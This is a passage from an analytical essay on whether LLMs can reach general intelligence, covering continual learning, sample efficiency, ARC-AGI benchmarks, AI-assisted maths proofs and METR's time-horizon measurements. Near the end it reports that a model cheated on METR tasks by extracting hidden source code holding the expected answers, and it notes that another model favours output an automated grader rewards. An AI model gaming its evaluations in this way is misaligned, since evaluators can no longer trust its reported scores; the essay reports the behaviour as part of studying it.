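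Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to make the change last with SEAL, a method they presented in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of the passage's implications. It is then trained on this material, and reinforcement learning rewards material that helps the updated model answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training, 33.5% after training on the passages themselves, and 47.0% after SEAL. Training on material written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, raised the score to 46.3%.

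So a model can learn to teach itself, and restating a text in several ways helps the model learn it. But SEAL did not solve forgetting, since the model's scores on earlier passages declined as it studied new ones. Testing each piece of study material also took 30 to 45 seconds, because it required training a model.

Google's nested learning aims to reduce forgetting by changing the design of the network. When a standard transformer is in use, its context changes with every token but its weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, argues for a range of update speeds between these extremes, so that some blocks of weights take up new information quickly while others change slowly and preserve the old. Their model Hope, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 57.2% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 52.3% for a transformer of the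 same size. That was only slightly better than the 56.8% scored by Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory that learns during use. Ordinary language tests are also a poor guide to whether a network can build up a year of experience.

### What the largest test of on-the-job learning measures

*Continual Learning Exam* has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. In one task, a chip engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a bug, backports the fix, obtains a security sign-off and then writes a notice to customers. The exam tested 17 combinations of models and harnesses. The models' weights stayed fixed, but agents could carry notes and reusable skills from one assignment to the next.

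The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. The scoring makes it hard to tell whether these figures show that agents can't learn from experience. After a first failure, the agent gets a hint about what was wrong and one more try. A second failure ends the task, and every later assignment counts as failed. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the tasks, which is close to the actual results. An agent also has to meet every criterion in an assignment, and there are 27 on average. If it had a 97% chance of meeting each one, independently of the rest, a single submission would have a 44% chance of passing.

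The 47.7% therefore reflects ability and thoroughness as well as learning. If later assignments are harder, systems might be learning even when their pass rate stays steady. The effect of feedback is better evidence of how much they learn. Across systems, the median gain from a second try with a hint was only 5.3 percentage points over a single try without one.

Isolating the effect of learning requires running the same agent twice, with and without its accumulated experience. Asawa and colleagues built their gain metric to do this, and Mirtaheri and colleagues used the same kind of comparison.

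### How much data a learner needs

A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. The K2 Team pretrained its LLM on 15.1 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Researchers call a learner sample-efficient if it needs little data or practice, and by this count LLMs are far less sample-efficient than children.

The BabyLM challenge tests how much a model can learn from about as much language as a child encounters, with a limit of 100 million words. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, picked the grammatical sentence in 85% of test pairs, while Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, did so in 84%. On tests of sentence understanding, ELC-BERT scored 78% and Llama 2 scored 84%. A network evidently doesn't need trillions of words to learn English grammar. But no BabyLM model can draft a contract or write a useful program. Entrants also trained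 their models on the same text many times, and in 2024 the organizers found that entries trained with more compute scored higher, so extra computation made up for some of the missing data.

Konwoo Kim, Suhas Kotha and colleagues studied that exchange in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025). They used only 200 million training tokens, penalized large weights much more heavily than usual and combined several models. They estimated that this recipe, taken to its limit, needed 5.17 times less data than a standard one. That improvement is large for one paper but very small compared with a factor of 100,000.

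Critics of the comparison say that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped the brain. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, most of it unrelated to the brain, which is too little for a library of facts but could be enough for a very good learning algorithm and some useful expectations about the world. Sutskever accepts evolution as the explanation for sight and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which people learn from little data even though both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period".

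Children also learn through other senses and by acting. And an LLM learns far more from its text than a child does, including dozens of languages, medicine and law. Nobody has learned all that, so it isn't clear how many words a person would need to do it.

How much an LLM and an adult worker each learn from the same new experience may be a fairer comparison than how many words each has seen. A new employee arrives with a body of knowledge and an evolved brain, and an LLM arrives with its pretraining. In the Kalamang test, the model performed comparably to a person with the same book. LLMs compare much less well when they learn through reinforcement learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent made 16 attempts per round at every task, while a good employee often learns from one mistake. LLMs seem to be fairly efficient at learning what fits in a prompt, but inefficient at acquiring lasting skills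 through practice.

### Whether frequent retraining would be enough

Proponents of scaling can accept most of this argument and still deny that AGI needs a new kind of learner. A model can learn within its context during the week, and its developer can then train it on that week's experience. In reply to Patel, a co-writer of *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, described a scenario in which developers fine-tune models on data from real jobs every week, then every day, until better methods replace fine-tuning. Greenblatt thinks people also learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each update, but that both are differences of degree and are shrinking.

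Unlike employees, AI systems can also be copied, and a developer can pool what thousands of copies have learned in different jobs. Even a system that learns slowly might then overtake a person who learns quickly but works alone. Sutton agrees that sharing knowledge between copies would save an enormous amount of relearning, but he warns that material from outside could corrupt the mind that absorbs it.

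Pooling works best for lessons that many workplaces share, but Sutton's big world hypothesis is about lessons that few share. A law firm may have 30 examples of how one partner likes a brief, and it won't want its competitors' models to learn from them. Retraining every night doesn't help if 30 examples are too few. The reply therefore depends on how efficiently models learn from small amounts of private experience, which more public data would improve only indirectly.

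A long trial in a real workplace could test this argument. Patel's standard is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would. An employer could give the same job to new human staff, to an agent that keeps all its notes and is retrained every night, and to a copy of that agent that is reset every morning. The difference in performance between the two agents would measure what the first had learned on the job, excluding what the model knew on its first day. The employer would also have to repeat some first-month tasks to detect forgetting, and count the hours engineers spent preparing the training.

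If the learning agent improved as fast as the new staff each month, in-context learning with retraining would be enough for that job. The reply would be much weaker if the agent stopped improving after a few weeks while the staff kept improving, and if the next two generations of models plateaued at the same point despite longer contexts and more training.

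## Whether models can solve problems unlike their training data

Users will bring a model cases that its training did not cover, however often its developer retrains it. Marcus thinks neural networks handle such cases unreliably because of how they represent rules. Chollet doubts that most tests can detect whether a system handles them, because a developer can get a high score by training on enough data. Both made their arguments well before ChatGPT, and results from 2026 count against parts of both arguments.

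### Marcus and the missing variable

In 1998 Marcus described a small network that he had trained to copy binary numbers. He trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0110. When he tested it on odd numbers, such as 1111, it returned 1110, because training had only pushed the last output towards 0. People who see the same examples usually conclude that the output equals the input for every number.

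Marcus's explanation is that people have a rule with a variable in it ("for any x, give back x"), whereas the network has associations between particular inputs and outputs. Those associations work well until new cases differ from the training data, a difference researchers call distribution shift. He therefore wants AI systems to include symbolic components, which store explicit rules and apply them to any value, as a spreadsheet does with formulas.

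LLMs copy unfamiliar strings easily, so the original example no longer applies to them. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found parts of the transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. This mechanism comes close to a variable, and the network learned it in training. Other failures lasted longer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Models often subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%.

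### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet turned his definition into a formula. Simplified, it is

$$\text{intelligence} = \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}}\left[\frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

- Priors are what the system already had built in about the task.
- Experience is the relevant information that it received while practising.
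- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution the practice leaves out.

Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of the shortest possible computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so the formula is a guide to designing tests. The denominator for an LLM may include trillions of tokens of training data, so its score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless those tokens help little with the task.

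An employer who only needs a system to do its current job can ignore how many examples it took to learn that job. The number matters when the job changes, because a system that needed a million examples to learn the old job may need a million more to learn the new one.

### Puzzles with unstated rules

Chollet's 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small coloured grids. A few examples show an input grid and the output that a hidden rule produces, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new input. Here is a simple puzzle of this kind, with colours written as digits, 0 for an empty cell and 5 for grey:

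| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 0 0 5 0 | 2 2 2 5 0 | 0 7 0 0 0 | 0 7 7 7 7 | 4 0 0 0 5 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 0 3 0 0 5 | 0 3 3 3 5 | 1 0 5 0 0 | 1 1 5 0 0 | 0 0 6 5 0 |

A rule that fits all the examples is that each colour spreads to the right until it meets grey or the edge. The first example would also fit "colour the next two cells", but the second rules that out, since the 7 spreads over three cells and the 1 over only one. The top row of the answer is therefore 4 4 4 4 5, and the other two rows stay as they are. Having seen the colour 7 many times in training doesn't help a model find this rule.

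Scaling up pretraining barely raised scores on this test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, an early version of o3, trained to reason at length, scored 75.7%. This supports Chollet's scepticism about pretraining alone, but not scepticism about pretraining combined with training to reason. However, ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop to run these tests, admitted that many of the puzzles could be solved by a brute-force search through possible programs and were a poor measure of general intelligence.

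ARC-AGI-2 (2025) uses the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on context. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, and OpenAI reports 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Smaller systems have reached similar scores. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score in ARC Prize's contest for offline systems rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, used open-source AI, according to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

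### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 turn-based games that come without instructions or a stated goal. The player has to find out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to get there. People with no preparation solved all of them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions on each level with that of the second-best of ten first-time human players:

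$$\text{level score} = \min\left[1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right]$$

An AI system that takes ten times as many actions as the human player scores 1%. A system could therefore score 62.7% by completing every level with 26% more actions than the human player, so that score doesn't mean it failed over a third of the games.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed much as Marcus would have expected. The Decoder's article *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by the two models. Opus worked out within six moves that one button turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to aim the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout because the two looked loosely alike.

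Scores then rose very quickly. The table lists models roughly in order of release. Its last column gives scores under settings that let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
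| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The figures for Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 come from Faisal's report in December. ARC Prize's first report in March gave Opus 4.6 0.25%, and a revision in April raised it. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said when the test came out that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. The progress was therefore real by a standard he set in advance. ARC Prize is now preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test inventing ideas rather than working out rules.

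### What the harness adds

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI had complained about this in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the two settings on. A rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so OpenAI's claim of a tripling probably uses a different baseline. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that general settings open to every customer are fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark are not. An earlier test with Duke University illustrates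 his distinction. With a harness hand-made for one game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. The headline overstates the harness's role. Similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3%, so most of the difference between that and 99.9% presumably comes from the model. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more relevant to whether the whole recipe can handle an unfamiliar game, because memory between moves is an ordinary part of the recipe and contains no hints about the game.

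Astra's run on the Standard harness cost $26,098, and the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817. Even if the test had included all 110 games that are not public, the cheaper run would have cost $171 a game, enough to pay a person $30 an hour for almost six hours. The score counts actions and ignores computation. Chollet's formula also ignores computation, though he has suggested adding it. More thinking can still save money. At medium effort on the Standard harness, Astra's run cost more, $48,090, and scored 38.6%, because it took more moves.

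### Practice or adaptation?

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This efficiency would earn a high score under Chollet's formula, unless Astra's training contained many similar games, in which case its priors were large.

Developers have been able to study ARC-AGI-3's format since ARC Prize previewed an early version in summer 2025, and one independent test suggests that this helped. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic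 trained the model on.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) had already warned in *ARC Prize 2025* of a kind of overfitting that depends on such knowledge. For example, Google's Gemini 3 had correctly matched digits to ARC's colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The test games are private, so models can't have memorized their solutions, but a model could learn from hundreds of similar games what such games tend to involve. I think the scores show real adaptation to new rules within a familiar genre, but they are weaker evidence of how models would do in an unfamiliar one.

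### Very small networks that score well

Networks with no general knowledge can also solve some ARC puzzles. In 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), with 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading LLM. In ARC Prize's tests, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize also found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. Most of HRM's performance came from refining its answer repeatedly and from training on the example pairs of the same puzzles it was tested on.

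Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with only about 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a 75-million-parameter transformer reached 76% after about four hours of training and testing on one chip. Its designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into the network and created more training examples by altering existing ones. The transformer scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

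None of these networks can read a sentence, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 can't be proof of general intelligence. Nor is scale the only way to achieve a high score. The same score means more when a system hasn't been prepared for grid puzzles, which is Chollet's original point about priors. The scores of commercial LLMs are therefore hard to interpret, because their developers don't say how many puzzles were in the training data.

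### Apple's longer puzzles

Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested a simpler kind of shift in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by keeping a puzzle's rules fixed and making the puzzle bigger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The other puzzles involved swapping coloured checkers, rearranging blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river.

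"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without long reasoning. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on harder ones, but every model scored zero beyond a certain puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude was nearly perfect with five discs (31 moves) but failed with ten (1,023 moves). As puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt barely changed that size.

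Marcus took the study as strong confirmation of his view. Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with Claude and later described as partly a joke that contained mistakes. Two of his objections have merit, to different degrees:

- **Output length.** The models had to write out every move, and some stopped because the list was too long. At roughly ten tokens a move, ten discs need about 10,000 tokens and 13 discs about 82,000, while Claude's limit was 64,000. The limit makes the largest puzzles impossible but doesn't explain failures at ten discs.
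- **Unsolvable cases.** With six or more pairs and a boat for three, nobody can solve the river puzzle, yet the study counted these cases as failures. This is a plain error. It doesn't excuse Claude's failure with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for 15 discs, and they wrote one. Knowing a method is a different ability from applying it thousands of times without a mistake, which most people can't do.

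Later in 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they tested only solvable river crossings, models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time. The most dramatic claim in Apple's study was therefore partly an artefact of including unsolvable crossings, but the models of 2025 were unreliable at carrying out long procedures. These results are little evidence of whether the models could work out a new rule, because the prompts included the rules.

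### New mathematics

Unsolved problems avoid one difficulty with puzzles, because no complete solution can be in the training data. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October it released more than 700 further papers. Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, said one result related to the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal". According to an AI-generated summary published with her article, some of the papers were later corrected or withdrawn.

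Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis itself. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step.

A Lean check leaves open only whether the theorem in the file is really the famous problem. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which support Lean and its library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof the day after the release. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* conflicts with this, reporting that nobody outside the team had checked the statement. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, not the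 more general version that Alpöge also claims.

As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. A second paper by Alpöge, with Tristan Buckmaster, claims a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. This result is less secure because its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released when Hindustan Times reported on the paper.

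In the account that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler case that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and proposed a crucial step that he thought would astonish other mathematicians. The argument builds on a known method by Stepanov, as most human proofs build on earlier work. Still, I don't see how anyone can now claim that LLMs only repeat solutions from their training data.

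It is less clear how well the result fits Chollet's idea of intelligence. Models have trained on an enormous amount of mathematics, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing to attempt the Millennium problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. An academic suggested that OpenAI's model may have drawn on his unpublished Navier–Stokes work, which OpenAI denies.

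### Success where answers can be checked

Mathematics, programming and puzzle games all give reliable feedback, so they suit both reinforcement learning and running many attempts. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, the model sees the effect of each move immediately. Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes from the Riemann proof that these methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". That would include a lot of engineering and much of AI research.

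A model that can solve problems software can grade would not obviously be able to plan a wedding, an example from Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. A wedding happens once, the couple may not know what they want until they see it, and software cannot grade the plan. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. It also seems good at producing whatever an automated grader will score highly. Most of the user feedback he collected was negative.

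Users' impressions are weaker evidence than a benchmark, and people, too, judge badly without feedback. But thezvi's account concerns a model from the same family as the one that completed ARC-AGI-3, so solving unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee good judgement about an ordinary request. Success in checkable domains shows that a model can adapt when it can easily test its guesses. General adaptability also requires working out what counts as a good result when nobody has defined one, and neither ARC-AGI-3 nor mathematics tests that well.

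### Are these the hybrids that Marcus wanted?

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into logical rules, written in a compact shorthand it made up to track the state of play. Marcus had argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them.

If he means that reliable reasoning needs explicit symbols, he has a good case. Without Lean, few mathematicians would have believed Alpöge's proof within a day. In 2025, Zhao Song and colleagues gave reasoning models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles, and the models then beat their non-reasoning counterparts at every level of difficulty. Alexis Fox and colleagues won one of ARC Prize's 2026 awards for a system that lets a model use code to search its complete history of a game.

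But Marcus also argued that networks would not get such abilities from training alone, and Astra is evidence against that claim. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, no engineer designed its shorthand. The model writes rules as text, one token at a time, as it writes everything else. If training can teach a network to write symbols and pass the exact computation to an interpreter, developers can get a hybrid without a new architecture and keep scaling the one they have. Marcus complains, fairly, that OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so it could have a hidden symbolic component.

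A program applies its rules faithfully, but somebody has to choose those rules first. GPT-5.5 could have written flawless code for Breakout and still lost, because the game was about key combinations. When a model uses a code interpreter, distribution shift causes errors earlier, as the network identifies what kind of situation it is in. Marcus calls the robustness of Astra's ability "THE key question", and Ning's result for Opus 5 is a reason to take him seriously.

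Hand-designed hybrids have done less well so far. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a solver with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the best neural entry of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. That is higher than the neural entry's winning score of 24% a year earlier, but far below Chen's 91.25%.

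## Whether errors build up over long tasks

LeCun's claim that an LLM's errors multiply as its output gets longer rests on a short calculation. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$ is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct. Better training lowers $e$, but while $e$ is above zero, a long enough answer will fail. LeCun presented the formula at New York University as a reason LLMs that write one token at a time are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The same reasoning applies to an agent's actions if $n$ is the number of steps instead of tokens.

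### Independence and recovery

LeCun's slide says that the formula assumes "independence of errors". It also assumes that nothing can undo an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether these assumptions hold for a system that checks its work. With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance that the work is correct at the end depends heavily on what kind of repair is possible:

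| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| The agent repairs nine errors in ten immediately | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| The agent has a 10% chance at every later step of repairing the work | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Immediate repair cuts the effective error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, so the agent gets ten times as far before the same decline. LeCun could fairly say that this only postpones failure. But if errors can still be repaired later, each step has a 1% chance of making correct work wrong and a 10% chance of correcting work that is wrong. The chance that the work is correct then settles at $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, or about 91%, however long the task. It therefore declines exponentially only if some errors become permanent.

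Some errors build up over long tasks because they go unnoticed or can't be undone. A coding agent can recheck its work when a test fails, but an agent that has emailed the wrong client can't take the message back, and one that has misunderstood a request may never notice. In Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Lean rejects a faulty step and the prover can try again. If a mistake in any of the proof's 17 million lines had been final, even odds of a correct proof would have required an error rate below one line in 24 million.

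Errors aren't independent either. Suppose half of all tasks have no risk of error and the other half have a 2% risk per step. The average risk is still 1% per step, but 57% of 100-step tasks succeed instead of 37%. Errors can also make later errors more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that LLMs made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes, though models trained to reason largely avoided this. They also used the formula to argue for scaling, because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Cutting $e$ from 1% to 0.1%, for example, allows tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

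LeCun prefers an energy-based model, which scores a whole answer instead of committing to one token at a time. Turning these scores into probabilities requires summing over every possible answer, and there are far too many to do so. An LLM sums only over its vocabulary at each step. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that both designs still face this computational burden, but at different points.

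The blogger jyesawtellrickson points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that world models that predict one step at a time also drift from reality. V-JEPA 2's robot limits the drift by taking a new picture after every movement and planning again. An LLM agent does much the same when it reads the result of each command before choosing the next.

### How METR measures long tasks

The best-known data on how success declines with length come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organization observed that agents often had more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step, which fits LeCun's intuition. Its current method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, goes like this:

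1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. An agent makes six attempts at each task, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success $p$ to the human time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

4. METR finds the value of $t$ at which $p$ is 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value at which $p$ is 80%.

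Here $\alpha$ reflects the agent's general ability, and $\beta$ reflects how fast its success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures difficulty rather than how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. The 228 tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 95% interval for that model ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

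Those intervals widened because the test was running out of hard tasks. Cotra calls it nearly saturated and says that METR more often had to guess how long humans would take on its longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but the larger set soon ran short of hard tasks too. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

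The shorter end of the scale has problems too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks lack a valid measured human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. They also found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

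In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on just five tasks, chosen mainly because they were long and difficult.

METR published new measurements in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful. This was a failure of judgement,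 so it isn't evidence that small errors build up.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord applied LeCun's kind of reasoning to METR's data. In Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, he proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its 50% horizon $h$ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom, and it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $2^{-t/h}$. Setting this to 80% gives

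$$t = h \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 0.32\,h$$

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

The measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are lower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, METR originally estimated an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a ratio of about 0.09. So the 50% horizon greatly overstates how long a task one can safely hand over.

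In February 2026 Ord rejected a constant failure rate and concluded that the risk of failure declines as a task goes on. An agent that got through the difficult beginning would then probably finish. However, Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't support this conclusion. Any ratio of a quarter or less would also appear if each task had a constant failure rate, but the rate was much higher for some tasks than others.

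For example, suppose an agent's half-life is 20 minutes on a third of tasks, 5 hours on another third and 50 hours on the rest. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon is 23 minutes and its 50% horizon is 254 minutes, which also gives a ratio of 0.09. The agent does better on long tasks than a constant half-life of 254 minutes would predict, succeeding 37% of the time at 10 hours rather than 19%.

METR's data do contain such a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The consistent failures look more like a lack of particular skills, which more training might supply, than a build-up of random errors.

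Zhao used repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, a model should be as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task, because the total time in which it can fail is the same. If the risk declines during a task, succeeding in both one-hour attempts should be as likely as succeeding once at a task longer than two hours.

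Zhao found no model for which the data clearly showed a declining risk of failure. For five leading models in METR's older data, the risk seemed to rise, as it would if errors compounded. In the newer data, that result disappeared when he used only tasks with measured human times. Even without compounding errors, the risk could appear to rise if difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a human needs. These findings depend on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify. AI assistants also did much of the mathematics and coding for his preprint. The evidence is enough to reject one constant failure rate for all tasks, but not to show what happens to the risk within a task.

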